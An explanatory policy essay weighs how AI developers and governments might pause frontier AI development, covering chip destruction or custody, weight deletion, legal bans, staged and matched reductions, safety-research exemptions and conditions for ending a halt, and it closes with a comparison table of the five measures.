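Anthropic warns that a slowdown "could leave everyone less safe" if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up. If one laboratory paused alone, another would become the front-runner. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Nobody can yet verify such a slowdown, so the statement does not oblige Anthropic to do anything now.

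In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways a developer can slow down alone. It can "burn a lead", using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will pass it. A developer that makes its restraint hard to reverse may intend to burn a lead but end up dropping out, because its lead runs out while it is still rebuilding what it gave up.

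The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because it relies partly on distilling their models and using their methods. The Project thinks this leaves room for a temporary American slowdown, since the United States could speed up again if China came close. That would not hold if American developers had given up the means to speed up. In the earlier example, a developer that had deleted its weights and sold its chips needed 12.5 months to regain its old level, even if it could rent replacements, so it would fall behind China even if it decided to resume on the first day of the halt.

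But racing ahead may not preserve the lead either. AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against government hackers, so China might steal a dangerous model soon after one of them built it. If the companies slowed down and improved their security, their lead at the most dangerous stage might even grow.

Many supporters of a pause reply that they never proposed stopping alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes opponents who answer every call for a mutual, enforceable agreement by attacking a unilateral pause.

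Carlsmith thinks cooperation may be easier than the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In his example, a country expects a 50 percent chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its rival does, but only 10 percent if both go slowly. Each country should then race if it expects the other to race, but may prefer to go slowly if the other does too.

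Suppose a country values a future that it dominates at 100 and extinction at zero. On these figures, racing while its rival goes slowly is worth 50 to it, and going slowly together is worth 90 percent of the value it places on a shared future. Going slowly together is therefore worth more if the country values the shared future at 56 or above.

If both countries see the situation this way, irreversibility can help. A country that visibly gives up its ability to race removes its rival's fear of losing, which is one of the main reasons to race. But a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race anyway. The country that gave up its ability to race would then face the 60 percent risk with no quick way to change it.

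### Where chips, staff and customers would go

A developer that halts alone frees chips, researchers and customers for its competitors, whichever measure it chooses. A national law that binds every developer can prevent much of this within that country. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws and points out that governments already require detailed safety cases for aircraft and nuclear power.

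The same problem arises between countries. In March 2026, Marginal Revolution published questions from the policy analyst Dean Ball, in *A bilateral AI pause?*, about a pause agreed by the United States and China. Ball asks whether the two governments would need capital controls to stop American investors from funding chip factories, data centres and laboratories in other countries, and whether they would have to revoke researchers' passports. He notes that autocratic regimes commonly do both, so he wonders whether the agreement would need to include every country that could host large data centres.

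*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* largely accepts that last point. The agreement it proposes would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join, so researchers who moved there would have little to work with. If these export controls worked, governments would have less need to restrict where people and money could go. MIRI expects that the United States and China could persuade or pressure nearly all other countries to join.

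### A halt that turns out to be a mistake

If a halt proves unnecessary, or researchers solve the safety problem sooner than expected, every extra month of rebuilding delays the benefits of safe AI. Carlsmith compares the AI risk that a delay removes with the other risks people face while they wait. He assumes that an average person has a 0.75 percent chance of dying each year, and that civilization has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe unrelated to AI that would destroy its future. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though maybe not for decades.

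These figures also give a rough estimate of the harm irreversibility could do. Suppose everyone agrees it is safe to resume, but the developers need two years to rebuild. Under Carlsmith's assumptions, an average person would run a 1.5 percent risk of dying in that time, and civilization a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work Carlsmith discusses, puts the yearly risk of death at 2.5 percent, or about 5 percent over two years. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they should generally want a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith accepts longer delays because he gives great weight to future generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out.

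The best argument for risking an unnecessary halt is that people can recover from one but not from extinction. MIRI adds that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so governments should call a halt too early rather than too late.

A country may also want its capacity back because another country has broken an agreement. One Plan A author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening within ten years. Another Plan A author estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's computing capacity. In January 2026, that would have been at least 75,000 H100 equivalents, three quarters of the cluster in the earlier examples. This hidden cluster would be the most powerful in the world if every other country had destroyed its chips, but countries that had placed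 their chips in custody at home could respond within weeks.

Plan A suggests that both powers keep an agreed reserve of chips in storage, to fall back on if the deal failed and mutually assured compute destruction eliminated the rest. A reserve lets the honest side respond to cheating, but it also lets either side resume AI development sooner.

### Who decides that the halt is over

Ball first asks what goal the two countries in a bilateral pause would have to reach before they resumed. He then asks who would decide whether they had reached it, and what would happen if the countries disagreed. Anthropic likewise says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who adjudicates.

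MIRI's draft suggests several conditions for lifting its restrictions, including a record of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods for controlling superintelligence work, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. Leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentrated power. If the United States and China disagreed about whether the world had met these conditions, the restrictions would stay in force, and the country that wanted to resume development would have to persuade the other, leave the agreement, or cheat.

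The critical essay on Plan A, *AI 2040*, argues that the two powers would be unlikely to agree on a better procedure, because a rule that suited one would tend not to suit the other and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

The decision also requires information that rivals want to keep secret. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's methods without passing them to competitors. Carlsmith thinks this would be much harder internationally, because the United States would assume that anything it showed Chinese inspectors would reach a secret Chinese project, and vice versa.

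A long rebuilding time makes the decision even harder. Suppose rebuilding takes two years. If officials allow it only after every condition is met, the world waits two more years for no benefit. If they let developers start early, the chips and staff will be ready before anyone knows whether it is safe to use them.

### Removing capacity in stages

A developer or state can limit its losses by giving up capacity gradually and checking the results before going further. MIRI's draft has a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures. AI Futures Project suggests that the American government could start with a temporary rule requiring companies to use all their computing to serve outside customers. The companies would keep earning money and could return to training once the rule ended.

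But the early stages add little delay. In the earlier example, a training run takes 290 days on 100,000 H100s. It would take 387 days on 75,000, 580 on 50,000 and 1,160 on 25,000. Removing the first 25,000 chips adds 97 days, while removing the third 25,000 adds 580. A government that changed its mind might never reach the later stages, which add most of the delay.

### Matching a rival's steps

Two rivals can limit their risk by taking turns, with each step depending on the other's last one. Suppose two countries have a million training chips each and take turns scrapping a tenth of what they have left. Whichever goes first never has more than 10 percent fewer chips than the other, so neither risks much at any step. But after ten rounds each still has about 349,000 chips, and they need 22 rounds to scrap 90 percent. If inspectors took a month to check each round, that would take nearly two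 years, and for much of that time either country could quickly resume AI development.

AI Futures Project similarly proposes that the United States tighten its limits on risk if China does the same and relax them if China speeds up. A government can relax a rule in a day but cannot recover scrapped chips, so such matching works better with legal limits or with chips held in custody than with chips destroyed. Matching also makes the delay depend on whichever country is less willing to continue it.

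### Exempting safety research

Governments could let developers keep some computing for safety research, but this research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable, since many projects do both. AI Futures Project would avoid having to separate them by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety research. A company that disguised ordinary development as safety research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. In the main version of the proposal, companies would use at least 70 percent of their computing to serve customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research, leaving up to 5 percent for making models more capable.

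The paper's model assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing would, so the exemption would double the effective resources for capability research. The paper therefore proposes starting with a safety share of about 5 percent, which would be tolerable even if companies misused all of it. Publication could also lead companies to keep their best code out of the experiments, which would make the results less useful.

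An exemption can remove much of the delay that the other measures create. If a developer keeps its strongest model and an experienced team for safety research, it doesn't need to retrain the model or rebuild the team before resuming. If it also keeps a quarter of its 100,000 chips, it has enough for a large training run as soon as the restrictions end.

### Fixing the conditions for release in advance

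If the parties agreed at the start on conditions for ending a halt, its end would not depend entirely on later bargaining. AI Futures Project suggests having outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk that each company poses. The government would combine their estimates and could, for example, require companies to stay below a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. AI Futures Project calls this limit enormously high. For comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

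This arrangement might answer Ball's question about who decides, at least within one country. But it relies on subjective judgements, and companies would press the assessors to call their models safe. Carlsmith prefers conditions that apply again at each new level of capability, since researchers may never solve the safety problem permanently. He warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety, because the other risks continue while everyone waits.

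Automatic release would shorten the time a developer needs to resume. In the earlier example, a developer that had taken all the measures and could rent chips needed 29.5 months, including 12 to get the law repealed. If the ban ended automatically and the developer needed only one month to decide, the total would fall to 18.5 months.

### The five measures compared

Unless otherwise noted, the delays below apply to a developer that halts with 100,000 H100s and wants to regain its old level of capability. The delays overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

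| Measure | Delay added | Money lost | Who bears the loss | Can outsiders check it? | Closest weapons precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling or scrapping training chips | About 2 months if it can rent, 12 if it must buy | For 90,000 two-year-old chips, about $0.3 billion if sold at half price, $1.7 billion if shredded | The owner, or its landlords and lenders | Destruction, mostly; hidden or rented chips, much less easily | Destruction of missiles under the INF Treaty |
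| Placing chips in outside custody | Days or weeks if it can seize them; otherwise as long as renting or buying others | About $560 million a year for 90,000 idle chips; much less if they keep working | The owner; customers may lose privacy | Whether chips are present and switched off, yes; what running chips do, only partly | North Korea's freeze; Libya's equipment, for chips moved abroad |
| Deleting model weights | 9.5 months at first, about 1 month after two years | Perhaps $1 billion or more to retrain, plus up to $34 billion in revenue over six months | Shareholders, customers and researchers | No | South Africa's destruction of its bomb designs |
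| Binding the company or state by law | A day to several months for a company; a day to about a year for a state | For a company, $20 billion for each percentage point off a $2 trillion valuation | Investors; under a national ban, the whole industry and its customers | The legal text, yes; compliance, only with inspections | The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 |
| Dissolving research teams | About 8 months, less if AI can do the work | For 1,000 researchers, about $0.2 billion in severance and up to $5 billion in shares | The researchers, or the developer if it compensates them | Departures, yes; secret research, hardly | The accidental loss of know-how for making Fogbank |
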